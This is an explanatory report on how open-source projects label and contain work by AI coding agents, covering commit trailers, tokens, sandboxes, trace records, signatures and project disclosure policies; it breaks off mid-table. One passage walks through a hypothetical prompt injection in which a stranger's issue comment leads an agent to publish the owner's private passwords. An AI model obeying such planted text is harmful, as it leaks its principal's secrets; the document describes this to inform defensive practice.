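# Labelling and sandboxing of autonomous agent contributions in open-source software projects

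## What counts as an agent's contribution, and why mark and contain it?

Open-source software has source code that anyone may use, modify and share. Volunteers and companies develop it together, mostly in public, and many projects accept changes from people their owners have never met. Since 2025, a growing number of those changes have come from coding agents, AI programs that can carry out a whole programming task. Labelling means marking such work to show that an agent took part. Sandboxing means running the agent in an environment that restricts what it can reach on a computer and a network. A project can also limit the agent's rights in the project itself. Both practices depend on whether the agent acts under its own identity and rights or a person's, a choice that the person running the agent often makes without noticing.

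### How a change reaches a project

A project keeps its files and their revision history in a repository. A commit is one recorded change to those files, with an author's name and a short message. The message can end in trailers, which are structured lines that can, for example, name a co-author. GitHub, which is owned by Microsoft, hosts a large share of open-source projects. Its glossary defines public repositories as those anyone can view, and private ones as those only the owner and chosen collaborators can see.

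Outsiders can read a public repository but cannot change it directly. They usually contribute through a process that GitHub's *Contributing to open source* explains to newcomers. It begins with an issue, which is a public bug report or feature request. The contributor makes a fork, which is a personal copy of the repository under their own account. They download the fork and edit the code on a separate branch so that the main version stays untouched. They then commit the edits, upload them to the fork and open a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before anyone accepts it. The platform may then start continuous integration (CI) workflows, which are automated jobs that build the software and run its tests. A maintainer, who has the right to accept changes, then reads the proposal, may ask for corrections, and merges or closes it.

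Programs that work with the platform need credentials. One kind is an access token, which a program presents in place of a password and which grants a defined set of permissions. A program that holds a person's token can do whatever the token permits, and the platform attributes its actions to that person.

### Three degrees of involvement

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with external tools. The model proposes an action, such as running the tests, and software executes it and returns the result to the model. The loop continues until the model treats the task as complete. Code completion, by contrast, suggests a line or block of code that the programmer accepts or rejects.

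In practice AI enters a change to a project in one of three ways:

- **Accepted suggestions.** A person writes the code and accepts some completions along the way.
- **A reviewed agent change.** An agent writes the change, and a person reads it before submitting it.
- **An autonomous contribution.** An agent writes the change and submits it before any person has reviewed it.

In the rest of this report, an agent contribution is a commit, pull request, issue or review whose content an agent produced, regardless of who submitted it. This includes both reviewed agent changes and autonomous contributions. It excludes a commit in which a programmer accepted two lines suggested by autocomplete, although some labels cover such commits too.

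The division between code completion and agents follows Sheridan and Verplank's older scale of automation levels, which *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) applies to programming tools. Completion is at levels 2 and 3, where the computer suggests and the human chooses. Agents move towards level 5, where the computer acts after a human approves, or level 6 and above, where it acts alone.

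However, "autonomous" agents seldom merge the pull requests they submit. Chung and Hassan reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests, most of them from the middle of 2025. For three tools (Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent), an agent had started at least 96 per cent of the pull requests, while an automated account had merged fewer than 0.1 per cent. They treated the account behind the first commit as the initiator, and counted it as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or if its name contained a string such as "copilot" or "devin". An agent that commits under a person's login is therefore miscounted as a human. This may partly explain why they classed pull requests from OpenAI's tools as overwhelmingly human-initiated. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found no central bot account for OpenAI's agent Codex.

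A label is any mark that shows an agent took part, whether in an account name, a commit, a pull request or a signed record. Many labels do not separate the three degrees. For example, Microsoft's code editor VS Code could already add a trailer naming Copilot as co-author of a commit, but only for users who had switched the feature on. In April 2026, according to the Linux news site It's FOSS, Microsoft changed the default so that the editor added the trailer to every commit that involved any AI interaction, including inline completions. A commit in which the programmer had accepted one completed line then carried the same mark as a commit written entirely by Copilot.

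Khosravani and Mockus found the same ambiguity when they checked their own counts. They examined by hand 146 commits that they had correctly identified from AI signatures in the commit message, and judged that an agent had written 139 of them and a human had written the other seven, with an agent credited as co-author. They recommend treating such signatures as evidence that an agent touched the commit, not that it wrote the commit unaided. The labellers judged authorship from the message and the project's address, without having watched anyone write the code. Milanese and colleagues note that the division of labour inside a pull request "is not recorded explicitly". Some agent work carries no mark at all, because the agent edits files on a programmer's machine and the programmer commits them as usual.

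### A bug fix from issue to merge

Suppose a small open-source library converts written dates into a form that programs can compare. A user reports that it reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March even when the calling program asks for the day first. The library's owner hands the issue to a coding agent. The owner also has a private repository under the same account, which contains unreleased code and some passwords. A second maintainer reviews all changes to the library.

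The agent works with the owner's rights, so it can upload a branch directly without a fork. The table shows where in the task someone could attach a label or set a limit.

| Stage | What happens | Possible label | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The agent reads the report and the comments below it | A bot account as the issue's assignee | A rule about whose comments reach the agent |
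| Download | The agent copies the library and reads its code | None | A token that covers this repository only |
| Edit and test | The agent changes the date parser, installs packages and runs the tests | A log of the session | A sandbox around files, processes and network |
| Commit | The agent records the change | The author's name, or a trailer | A rule that keeps the agent off the main branch |
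| Pull request | The agent or the owner opens it | The account name, the description or a tag | Rules on who may open pull requests |
| CI workflow | GitHub runs the tests on the proposed code | None | Tests that run without access to passwords |
| Review and merge | The second maintainer reads the change and accepts it | The record of who approved | A required approval by a person |

If the owner gives the agent a personal token and sets no limits, the agent can complete every stage up to the pull request, and everything it does appears under the owner's name.

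### What can go wrong

The second maintainer sees a pull request from a colleague she trusts, and may assume that the colleague has thought about programs that rely on the old behaviour, when perhaps nobody has. If she asks why the fix changes a default setting, the answer may come from the owner, or from the agent through the owner's account. Reviewers decide how closely to read a change partly by whose name is on it, and here the name misleads her about who understands the change.

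Responsibility for the code can also become hard to trace. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement, which is clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability, which is responsibility for the code once it is in the project. A team can remain accountable for code that no person clearly approved, for instance when the repository's settings merge it automatically. In such cases, GitHub's event log records the account that executed the merge but not the person who decided on it. Even when a person merges a pull request, outsiders cannot assume that anyone read the code first. Of the pull requests that involved OpenAI's tools, 76.5 per cent had no recorded review stage between initial development and their end. Some people surely read the code without leaving a trace, but the record does not show how many.

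The other danger comes from what the agent reads. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository. Suppose a stranger comments on the date bug, saying that to reproduce it one must first copy the settings file from the owner's private repository into the pull request. A person would find this odd, but a language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's comment as text in the same input and cannot reliably tell which has authority. If it follows the comment, it uses the owner's token to open the private repository and publishes the passwords in a pull request that anyone can view. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Misunderstandings can do similar damage without an attacker, as when an agent deletes files the owner needed while tidying up.

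A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. In the example, it could keep the agent away from everything on the owner's computer except the library, and stop it from sending data to unknown addresses. It would not by itself prevent the leak just described, because the agent needs to reach GitHub to do its job and the private repository is also on GitHub. Only a narrower token would keep the agent out of that repository. The token would not protect the files on the owner's disk, so an agent with broad access to both GitHub and the disk needs a sandbox as well as a narrower token.

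A trailer naming the agent would not have kept the passwords private, and even a perfect sandbox would not have shown the second maintainer who wrote the date parser. But the identity an agent uses affects both labelling and access. According to GitHub's glossary, an application can act as a bot, independently of any user, or on behalf of a particular user, in which case GitHub shows the action as that user's, performed via an application. Applications called GitHub Apps can have their own identity, and an owner can grant them access to specific repositories with specific permissions. If the owner of the date library had used a GitHub App restricted to that library, the second maintainer would have seen a bot's name on the pull request, and the agent could not have opened the private repository. If an agent uses a person's token instead, the bot's name does not appear, and if the token has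 broad permissions, the agent is not confined to the one library either.

Giving an agent its own account does not make the agent answerable for its actions. GitHub's April 2026 terms of service forbid accounts registered by bots but permit machine accounts, which a human sets up only for automated tasks. The terms hold that human responsible for what the machine does.

### Bots before language models

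Well before coding agents existed, projects had to decide how automated contributors should present themselves. The most familiar early example is the dependency-update bot. Most software relies on other people's packages, and these bots watch for new versions and propose the corresponding change, often a single line. Dependabot, now owned by GitHub, works under a visible bot account, so Khosravani and Mockus could find 471,794 of its commits in a December 2024 index of public code by looking up the account. They describe such bots as running on predictable schedules, changing a narrow range of files and writing messages that follow a template. Reviewers could see at once that a change came from a bot, and the changes were small enough to check.

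Patches from the research bot Repairnator, by contrast, were submitted under a human identity. The bot watched public projects for failed test runs, reproduced the failures where it could, and tried to generate a patch before the developers had written their own. In *Human-competitive Patches in Automatic Program Repair with Repairnator*, Monperrus, Urli and colleagues (2018) report that they submitted its patches as Luc Esape, an invented software engineer in their laboratory who had a profile picture and came across as an eager junior developer.

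The team wanted to show that automatic repair could compete with people. By their definition, a patch had to arrive before the human fix and a developer had to judge it good enough to merge. They argued that earlier research had found people accept contributions from bots less readily than identical ones from humans. Developers who knew they were dealing with a bot might set a higher bar, and the test would measure prejudice as well as quality. So the team considered the disguise necessary. Later, "for sake of ethics", they disclosed Luc's real identity on each of his pull requests.

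During most of 2017, Repairnator analysed 11,523 builds with failing tests, reproduced the failure in 3,551 of them and found 15 patches, all of which came too late or were of poor quality. In the first half of 2018, developers merged five patches from the bot. The first was merged less than two hours after the build failed. The build failed at 12:30 on 12 January, the bot had a patch by 13:18, a team member approved its submission at 13:35, and the developer merged it with thanks at 14:10.

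A team member performed a quick sanity check on each patch before proposing it, so these were reviewed agent changes in today's terms, though Repairnator contained no language model. The developers were not told who had really written the code. The experiment also did not test its own premise. Monperrus and colleagues report no comparison group of patches submitted openly as a bot's, so we cannot tell from five acceptances under a false name how many would have been lost under an honest label. The study they cite as evidence of the bias examined answers on question-and-answer websites, not patches.

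Within a year the lead researcher was arguing for visible bots. In *Explainable Software Bot Contributions*, Monperrus (2019) wrote that "a good conversation is never anonymous" and that bots should have names and characters. Repairnator's early pull requests had come with a generic title such as "Fix failing build" and a short human-written message, and he observed that developers often ignore or reject contributions that arrive with no explanation. A bot needs an identity to explain a patch and answer questions about it. He also expected friendly names to make developers more forgiving, whereas Luc Esape had been created out of worry about prejudice.

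One of the five patches raised a question that a name could not settle: who owns a bot's contribution and is responsible for it? The patch went to a project of the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation, which KTH's *Intelligent bot Repairnator joins Eclipse* (2019) later reported that the bot itself was joining. A developer replied that the project could accept pull requests only from users who had signed the foundation's contributor licence agreement. This puzzled the researchers, because a bot cannot sign an agreement. They asked whether the contribution belonged to the person who operates the bot, the person who built it, or the designer of the repair algorithm, and which of them was responsible for it. The developer eventually merged the patch and thanked Luc for "going through the Eclipse process". Monperrus and colleagues do not report who signed the agreement.

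## Where is a label recorded, and who writes it?

The Eclipse developer who received Luc Esape's patch had little more than an account name, a profile picture and a short message to judge it by. A reviewer today can look for a label in more places: the account, the commit, the pull request page and sometimes a separate record of which lines an agent wrote. The person who submits the change controls most of these places.

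Many marks also disappear when a maintainer accepts the change. A maintainer can merge a branch with all its commits intact or squash them into one new commit containing the same changes. For a squash, GitHub drafts the new commit's message from the pull request's title, its description or the old commit messages, depending on the repository's settings, and the maintainer can edit the draft. The old commits stay visible on the pull request page, but someone who later downloads the project's history gets only the new one.

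| Place | Who writes it | What it means | After a squash merge | Can the submitter remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting account | The platform, from the credentials it receives | This account opened the pull request | Stays on the page and normally becomes the new commit's author | No, but they choose which account to use |
| Author and committer fields | Git, from settings on the machine | Whoever ran git had this name in the settings | GitHub fills them in again | Yes |
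| Trailer | The person, the agent or the editor | Depends on the trailer | Survives if the new message includes it | Yes |
| Description, tick boxes and tool footer | The person or agent that opens the pull request | A statement about how the work came about | Stays on the page; enters the history only if the new message includes it | Yes |
| Platform label | A maintainer or the project's own automation | The project has put the pull request in a category | Stays on the page only | Usually not |
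| Branch name | The agent or the person | A hint, by convention | Stays on the page only | Yes, before submitting |
| Line-level record | Software connected to the agent | Human, AI, mixed or unknown origin for a range of lines | Depends on the software | Yes |
| Signature | Software with access to a private key | This key signed exactly this commit | Does not carry over to the new commit | Yes, by committing again without it |
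| Session log | The company that runs the agent | This session produced these commits | The link survives if the new message includes it | They can remove the link from the commit |

### The account and the commit's two names

The platform fills in the account field of a pull request from the credentials used to submit it, so a submitter cannot type in another name. The owner of the date library determines which account appears by giving the agent either a personal token or an application with its own identity. Once the pull request is open, nobody can move it to a different account.

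The commit itself is much easier to manipulate. Git, the program that records the revision history, stores two identities in every commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who recorded it. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch someone else emailed. Git copies both identities from settings on the machine without checking them.

*Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) describes how to label commits made by OpenAI's Codex, which by default commits under the user's personal identity. A few lines in Codex's configuration file set environment variables that make git record "Codex" as the author, so that a team can review the agent's many small commits separately. Someone could use the same variables to record an agent's work under a colleague's name.

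According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every commit from its cloud-based Copilot coding agent lists Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as the co-author. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy* (Brooks, 2025), which sets out the Linux distribution Fedora's policy for the Fedora Council, states that "the contributor is always the author". Two commits with the same division of labour can therefore name software as the author in one project and a person in another.

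### What the trailers mean

Git can add some trailers automatically, but it does not check whether they are true. Their meaning comes from custom and each project's documentation.

The Co-authored-by trailer began as a way to credit two people for one commit, and GitHub displays the people it names beside the author. Several AI tools now use it to name themselves. The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts cloud-software projects such as OpenStack, gives it a different meaning. Under the policy it revised in September 2026, a Signed-Off-By or Co-Authored-By line means that a human takes responsibility for the whole commit, including any AI-generated parts, so a line crediting Claude as co-author would make no sense. In commits from GitHub's Copilot agent, the trailer names the human, so a reader has to check both the name and the author field to interpret it.

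The Generated-by and Assisted-by labels are specifically for tools. According to the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation proposed Generated-by first. Several projects, including OpenStack's Nova, the LLVM compiler project and the Linux kernel, later adopted Assisted-by because AI tools help developers in many different ways. The OpenInfra Foundation now recommends Assisted-by and still accepts Generated-by.

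This change of wording loses information, because Generated-by suggests that the tool produced the content, whereas Assisted-by can cover anything from one suggested function to a patch that an agent wrote alone. OpenInfra makes up for this by asking contributors to explain, in the message or in comments, how much of the change came from the tool. The trailer itself can contain very little. One example in Fedora's policy reads "Assisted-by: generic LLM chatbot", which identifies neither the product nor the model.

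A change without a trailer may still have involved a tool, even where contributors follow the rules. OpenInfra, for example, tells reviewers to consider dropping the label if people have substantially reworked the change during review.

### What a sign-off certifies

Signed-off-by refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that many projects use in place of a signed contributor agreement. Despite its name, the line involves no cryptographic signature. By adding it, a contributor certifies one of three things:

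- They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It builds on earlier work, and they have the right under that work's open-source licence to submit it with their changes.
- Someone else who made the same certification gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and of their sign-off indefinitely.

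The certificate concerns the right to submit code and predates coding agents. A contributor who directs an agent, corrects its output and adds some code can reasonably claim to have created the work in part. That claim is weaker for someone who submits an agent's patch unread. The third option does not help that contributor, because it requires another person who can certify the code. An agent cannot certify it, just as Repairnator could not sign Eclipse's agreement.

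Projects that accept AI-generated code tend to focus on whether the contributor has the right to submit it. OpenInfra asks contributors to verify that right just as they would for code that their employer owns. It also treats public-domain code as compatible with every open-source licence, which matters in the United States because a work that AI generates with no human creative input receives no copyright there. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI-generated code in Apache projects*, an unofficial draft, cites a 2025 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, for the rule that only natural persons can be authors. The model may still have reproduced someone else's licensed code. The draft describes this risk as low in typical use, but a contributor who signs off in good faith may not know that it has happened.

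Apache's contributor agreement also has a labelling rule written for people. Anyone who submits work that is not their original creation must submit it separately, give its source and mark it as "Submitted on behalf of a third-party". Read strictly, this rule might cover a patch an agent wrote alone. The draft repeats the rule but treats AI output that a person reviews and integrates as generally safe to contribute. It directs contributors to follow each project's own practice for disclosure, such as a note in the pull request description or an optional trailer.

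### The date fix as a commit

Suppose that the owner of the date library is called Mara Lind. She asks Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to fix the bug, reads the result and lets the agent commit it. Her library asks for an Assisted-by line and a sign-off. With both names displayed, the commit looks like this:

```
Author:  Mara Lind <mara@example.org>
Commit:  Mara Lind <mara@example.org>

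Honour day-first order for short numeric dates

The parser ignored the day-first option when both numbers
were 12 or lower, so it read "03/04/2026" as 4 March. Pass
the option through and add tests for both orders.

Claude Code wrote the patch and the tests. I read both, but
I did not check programs that rely on the old behaviour.

Assisted-by: Claude Code
Co-authored-by: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
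Signed-off-by: Mara Lind <mara@example.org>
```

The author and committer lines come from the git settings on Mara's computer, so they would be the same if the agent had made the commit while she slept.

The subject line and the paragraph below it, which the agent may well have written, describe the bug and the fix but not where the code came from.

The first-person paragraph is the most useful part for the second maintainer. She learns from it who wrote what and that nobody has checked older programs, so she knows where to look. No trailer contains this information, and Mara had to write it herself.

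Mara added the Assisted-by line to follow the library's rule. The line would be the same if the agent had only suggested a variable name. Claude Code added the Co-authored-by line by itself, so the commit now names the product in one trailer and the model in another.

With the Signed-off-by line, Mara certifies that she has the right to submit the code. Git inserts the line from her settings when the commit command includes a particular option, which an agent can add as easily as she can. The line is therefore a statement in her name, but it does not prove that she saw the code before it was submitted. An agent could also have written the sentence that begins "I read both".

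If the maintainer squashes this branch and keeps only the pull request's title as the message, the project's history loses both the explanation and the Assisted-by line. If the branch contains several commits and GitHub joins their messages, a trailer from an earlier commit can end up in the middle of the text. Git looks for trailers only in the last paragraph, so a program that searches for them may miss that one.

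### What the tools add by default

Claude Code has added a co-author line to its commits by default since at least August 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed the line as on unless the user turned it off. The line now names the model that made the commit, according to DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control*, a guide from a deployment software vendor. Anthropic also documents a default footer in pull request descriptions that reads "Generated with Claude Code".

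When the agent runs in Anthropic's cloud or someone steers it through the company's Remote Control feature, Claude Code instructs the model to add a third mark, a link to the session. The link goes in a Claude-Session trailer on commits and in the pull request description. A separate setting turns it off.

Users can remove the credits with one line. According to VelvetShark, a personal site, setting "attribution" to false removes both the co-author line and the footer. Reasons given there include contribution requirements at work and not wanting an AI to appear in one's contribution graph. Users can also replace the default text with their own, so Mara could have Claude Code write the Assisted-by line for her.

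A project can try to set the label for everyone. If Mara puts a Claude Code settings file in the library's repository, it applies to anyone who runs Claude Code in a copy of the library and overrides their general preferences. But as Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains, each person can override the shared file with a local one that stays out of the repository. An employer can impose managed settings that override both files. An open-source project can't impose such settings on outside contributors, so it can supply a default label but can't enforce it through the tool.

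Sources conflict on whether Codex adds a co-author line to commits by default. Vaughan (2026), in the independent guide *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, writes that since February 2026 Codex has added a line naming itself unless the user changes the setting. According to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, the setting takes effect only if the user has enabled a separate feature for git commits. In both accounts, an empty value disables the line. A user of OpenAI's forum who was analysing AI-assisted commits reported, in *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, that those from Codex seemed to carry no mark at all. OpenAI's own file is the better authority, so a maintainer should not count on seeing the line.

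Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a dashboard that the code-editor company Cursor offers on its team and enterprise plans. The dashboard estimates what share of committed lines AI wrote by comparing changes line by line with signatures of earlier AI output. It works only inside Cursor's product, so it doesn't help an outside maintainer who receives the code.

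Labelling by default can also credit a tool that the contributor did not use. In April 2026, Microsoft made VS Code credit Copilot by default. An employee merged the change without a release note, It's FOSS reported. TechRadar reported complaints that the line then appeared on commits where people had not used Copilot, including some who had turned off its chat features. The editor added the line after the user had finished writing the commit message, so the user did not see it before committing.

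The Microsoft employee who merged the change said it was meant to support something "some customers expect", and that many similar tools do the same. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a programmer who worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. Microsoft switched the default off again with version 1.119, but some of the false lines had already entered project histories. Someone opened an issue on the code platform of 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, to have one removed (*Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*). The message is part of the commit, so correcting it means replacing the commit and every later one that builds on it.

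The tools also differ in what produces the line. Vaughan describes the attribution in Codex as prompt-based, meaning that Codex instructs the model to write the trailer. Claude Code does the same for its session link. The model can fail to follow such an instruction and leave the line out. VS Code appended its line with ordinary program code, which avoids such omissions but credited Copilot with work that people had done themselves. Neither method adds a line when an agent edits the files and a person then commits them with a different program.

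### Marks on the pull request page

If a project has a pull request template in its repository, GitHub copies it into the description box when someone opens a pull request in the browser. Templates often include tick boxes, such as "I used an AI tool for this change". A tick box is a few characters of text in the description, so an agent can tick it, leave it empty or delete it. Software that opens a pull request through GitHub's API does not have to use the template. A tick therefore records what the submitter was willing to state, provided the submitter read the question.

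The description is still a good place for disclosure, since a reviewer sees it before reading any code and it has room for an explanation. It can be edited after the merge, but GitHub shows readers that it has been edited.

Platform labels are the coloured tags that projects use to sort issues and pull requests, such as "bug" or "ai-assisted". On GitHub, outside contributors cannot normally apply or remove them. A maintainer adds them by hand, or an automated job adds them after it finds evidence such as a ticked box or a known trailer. Such a label is therefore the project's own classification, but it is only as accurate as the evidence behind it. If Mara's colleague tags every pull request that has an Assisted-by line, contributors who omit the line also avoid the tag.

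Branch names are even weaker evidence. Vaughan recommends starting them with "codex/" followed by a session identifier, which provides a lightweight way to trace the agent's work. But anyone can use or avoid such a name. Projects usually delete the branch after merging, although the pull request page still shows its name.

### Records for individual lines

All the marks so far apply to a whole commit or pull request. If Mara rewrote two of the thirty lines that Claude Code produced, her trailers don't show which two. Git's `blame` command finds the commit that last changed each line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it cannot show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

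Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification published in January as version 0.1.0, proposes a common format for that missing information. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, also supports the format. Its own *Agent Trace* (2026) lists other supporters, including Cloudflare, Vercel and the team behind Google's agent Jules.

The basic unit is a trace record, a small structured file with an identifier and a time. It normally also names the commit it belongs to and the tool that made it. For each file the record lists the conversations with an AI model that contributed to it, and for each conversation the ranges of lines that resulted. A range can carry one of four types:

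- **Human:** a developer wrote the lines directly.
- **AI:** a model generated them.
- **Mixed:** a person edited AI output, or an AI edited human code.
- **Unknown:** nobody can determine the origin.

The record can also include the exact model and a link to the conversation. For the date library, it might attribute lines 42 to 67 of the parser to Claude Opus 5.5 and mark lines 50 and 51 as mixed, because Mara changed them.

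To find out where a line came from, a reader uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, then opens the trace record for that commit and file and looks for the range that includes the line. Line numbers in the record refer to the file as it was in that commit, so they stay correct even if someone later inserts lines above. If someone moves the code, software can find it again using an optional fingerprint of the range's content.

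A squash merge breaks this procedure at the second step. Blame returns the new commit, but the record belongs to an old commit that is no longer in the project's history. Cursor offers no solution and expects different programs to try different ones. *agentdiff 0.1.25*, a small open-source tool, identifies each record by its own number and treats the commit as additional information, so the record survives a squash. Software must still work out which new commit the record describes.

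The specification also deliberately leaves open where records are stored. The *agent-trace CLI*, another small tool, writes its records to a folder in the user's home directory, outside the repository. Users can share them through git notes, which are annotations that git keeps beside the commits. Git does not send notes with a branch by default, so an outside contributor would have to share the records deliberately before Mara's colleague could read them.

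The records also come from software on the contributor's own machine. It can monitor the agents it is connected to, but if Mara copies a function from a chatbot in her browser and pastes it into the file, the software may not be able to distinguish it from code she typed. The specification also excludes legal ownership and copyright, so even complete records would not replace the sign-off. In April 2026, Thoughtworks described the response as "early interest" from teams that need better traceability.

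### What a signature proves

Some contributors sign their commits cryptographically. They keep a private key secret and give the platform the matching public key. Git uses the private key to compute a signature from the commit's contents, which include a fingerprint of all the files, the link to the previous commit, the names of the author and committer, and the message with its trailers. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the contents, and the check fails if someone has since deleted an Assisted-by line.

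A valid signature proves that software with access to the private key signed exactly this commit, but not how the code was written. If Mara configures git to sign every commit automatically, it also uses her key to sign the commits Claude Code makes on her computer. GitHub then shows the same "Verified" badge beside her name whether she wrote the code or an agent contributed it autonomously, so her colleague might mistake the badge for evidence that she wrote it. Some hardware keys sign only after the owner touches them, which would show that Mara was at her desk but not that she had read the change.

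The same applies to signed line-level records. A later version of the tool, *agentdiff 0.1.30*, signs each record, which contains the agent's name, the model, part of the prompt and the line ranges. The signature protects a record from later alteration, but it doesn't correct a record that was already wrong when the tool signed it.

The old signatures also cannot carry over when a maintainer squashes a branch on GitHub's website, because each one belongs to a commit that the squash replaces. GitHub signs the new commit with its own key, which shows that the merge took place on GitHub.

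### When the platform runs the agent

GitHub can verify more when it runs the agent on its own servers, as it does with the Copilot coding agent. It knows which account set the task, holds the session log and receives the commits directly. It can therefore fill in the author and co-author from its own records. For other agents, it relies on what the submitter's machine sends.

Since March 2026, each of these commits has also had an Agent-Logs-Url trailer, which links to the full session log. GitHub says the link can be used to understand why Copilot made a change during review, or to trace the change later in an audit. The second maintainer could use the log to check whether the agent ever ran the old tests for month-first dates, which an Assisted-by line doesn't record.

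The trailer is still only text, so anybody can type one into a commit, and anybody who downloads the branch can rewrite the commits without it. The evidence is in the log on GitHub's servers, so a careful reader follows the link and checks that the session produced the commit. If a squash merge drops the trailer, the log may still exist, but the reader has to find it through the pull request.

GitHub also has information only about the session itself. The log shows that Mara started the task, but not whether she read the result before approving it or whether the instructions she pasted in came from another AI model. If she lets Claude Code fix the bug on her laptop, GitHub has no session log and receives just a commit with her name on it and a valid token.

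## What do projects ask contributors to disclose?

For that commit, the project depends on Mara to explain how much of the work Claude Code did. Some projects have written rules on what contributors in her position must disclose, but most popular projects seem to have none.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for rules on AI use in 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. They chose those with the most stars (users' bookmarks) that had at least 100 commits, including at least one in 2026. They found contribution guidelines in 752 repositories, and 158 of these contained terms such as "LLM" or "AI agents". They read the 158 by hand and rejected 45, for instance because the project itself was about AI. They also searched for separate AI policy files, which brought the final set to 118 repositories with AI rules for contributors.

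| What the policy contains | Policies | Share of the 118 policies | Share of the 1,000 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI help | 60 | 51% | 6.0% |
| Permits AI help without encouraging it | 32 | 27% | 3.2% |
| Discourages or forbids AI help | 26 | 22% | 2.6% |
| Requires disclosure, by the researchers' count | 60 | 51% | 6.0% |
| Requires a human in the loop | 88 | 74% | 8.8% |

About 78 per cent of the policies allow AI help and half require disclosure, but the 60 that require it cover only 6 per cent of the repositories. The true share of repositories requiring disclosure could be a little higher, because Hora and Robbes followed links to outside documentation only where a guideline file contained a single link. It could also be lower, because they counted some requests as requirements. For example, they counted Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, as requiring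 disclosure, although its maintainers wrote "We encourage disclosure" and added that they do not use it to police people's tools.

The 26 policies that discourage AI are just as mixed. The developers of Mastodon, a social network software, "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, while those of PostgREST, a database tool, forbid them. The figure of 22 per cent therefore includes policies that discourage AI without banning it.

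Written AI policies are much more common among large organisations than small projects. *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source*, a survey by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covers 86 major foundations and projects and lists 72 formal policies. Fedora and Apache have written positions on AI, but a contributor to a small library probably won't find one.

### Six policies compared

What projects ask for depends partly on why they want the information. The developers of LLVM, a large compiler project, write that their labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a machine generated. The OpenInfra Foundation wants people to be able to trace the work's origin if questions come up later. A note in the pull request description is enough for LLVM's purpose, but OpenInfra needs the disclosure in the project's history.

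The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance* recommends, but does not require, that contributors name any generative tool they used in the commit message, so that Apache's release software could later collect the names in a machine-readable provenance file.

Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* has the strictest rule of the six on when contributors must disclose AI use. Outside contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must disclose any use of AI and say which tool they used and how much it helped. Maintainers are exempt because they have already shown good judgement. The project blocks future contributions from people who submit bad AI-generated work by adding them to a public list, which other projects can consult.

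Hora and Robbes quote the maintainers of uv, a Python package installer, as requiring a human who understands what the AI produced and prohibiting autonomous agents. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a programming tool, adapted their *AI POLICY* from uv's. It has no general requirement to disclose AI-written code, but contributors must explain their changes in their own words and may not paste in an AI's answers to reviewers' questions. If they quote AI output as context, they must label it and add their own commentary.

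| Policy | What triggers disclosure | Where it goes | Autonomous contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, for Fedora | Required if "the significant part" comes from a tool unchanged; otherwise recommended where useful | Where authorship normally appears; for commits, an Assisted-by trailer | No explicit ban |
| OpenInfra Foundation | AI tools "materially shape" the work | A label in the commit message | Refused if no accountable human is identifiable |
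| Apache Software Foundation | Use of a generative tool; disclosure recommended only | The commit message | No rule |
| LLVM | "Substantial amounts" of generated content | The description, the commit message or wherever authorship normally appears | Refused, with one exception |
| Ghostty | Any use by an outside contributor | No fixed place | Refused in effect, since a person must understand all the code |
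| rust-analyzer, after uv | Only AI text quoted in a discussion | A marked quotation | Refused |

The Apache Software Foundation's documents conflict on which commit trailers can disclose AI use. One version of its guidance allows Co-authored-by, with the tool's name and version, as an alternative to Generated-by. *Policy recommendations for AI-assisted contributions*, an unofficial draft from the foundation, reserves Co-authored-by for humans.

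Other projects ask for more detail about how much AI helped. Hora and Robbes quote PicoClaw, which requires contributors to classify every pull request as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. Graphite's *AI contribution policy* requires contributors to write their own comments justifying every line of code they did not write themselves. If Claude Code had written 30 lines of the date fix and Mara had rewritten two, she would have to justify the other 28.

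### What counts as "significant"?

Few projects want contributors to disclose every minor correction, so most set a threshold. Fedora, for example, exempts routine help with grammar and spelling. But Hora and Robbes found that projects often describe the threshold with vague words such as "significant", "substantial" and "meaningful". Docusaurus, which builds documentation websites, asks contributors to say if "a significant portion" of their code is AI-generated. Hugo, another website builder, uses "a substantial part".

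Linebender, a group of open-source Rust projects, tries to define more exactly what contributors must disclose. They must say when a tool completed a function, but not when it completed a single line or a small block of routine code. As a rule of thumb, a completion counts as AI-written code if it has more than one semicolon, which usually ends a statement in Rust. Contributors must also disclose code they wrote themselves from an outline or plan proposed by a language model.

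Suppose Mara could have reached the same date fix in three ways. The table applies the wording of five policies to each.

| How the fix came about | Fedora | LLVM | OpenInfra | Linebender | Ghostty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code writes thirty lines and Mara changes two | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
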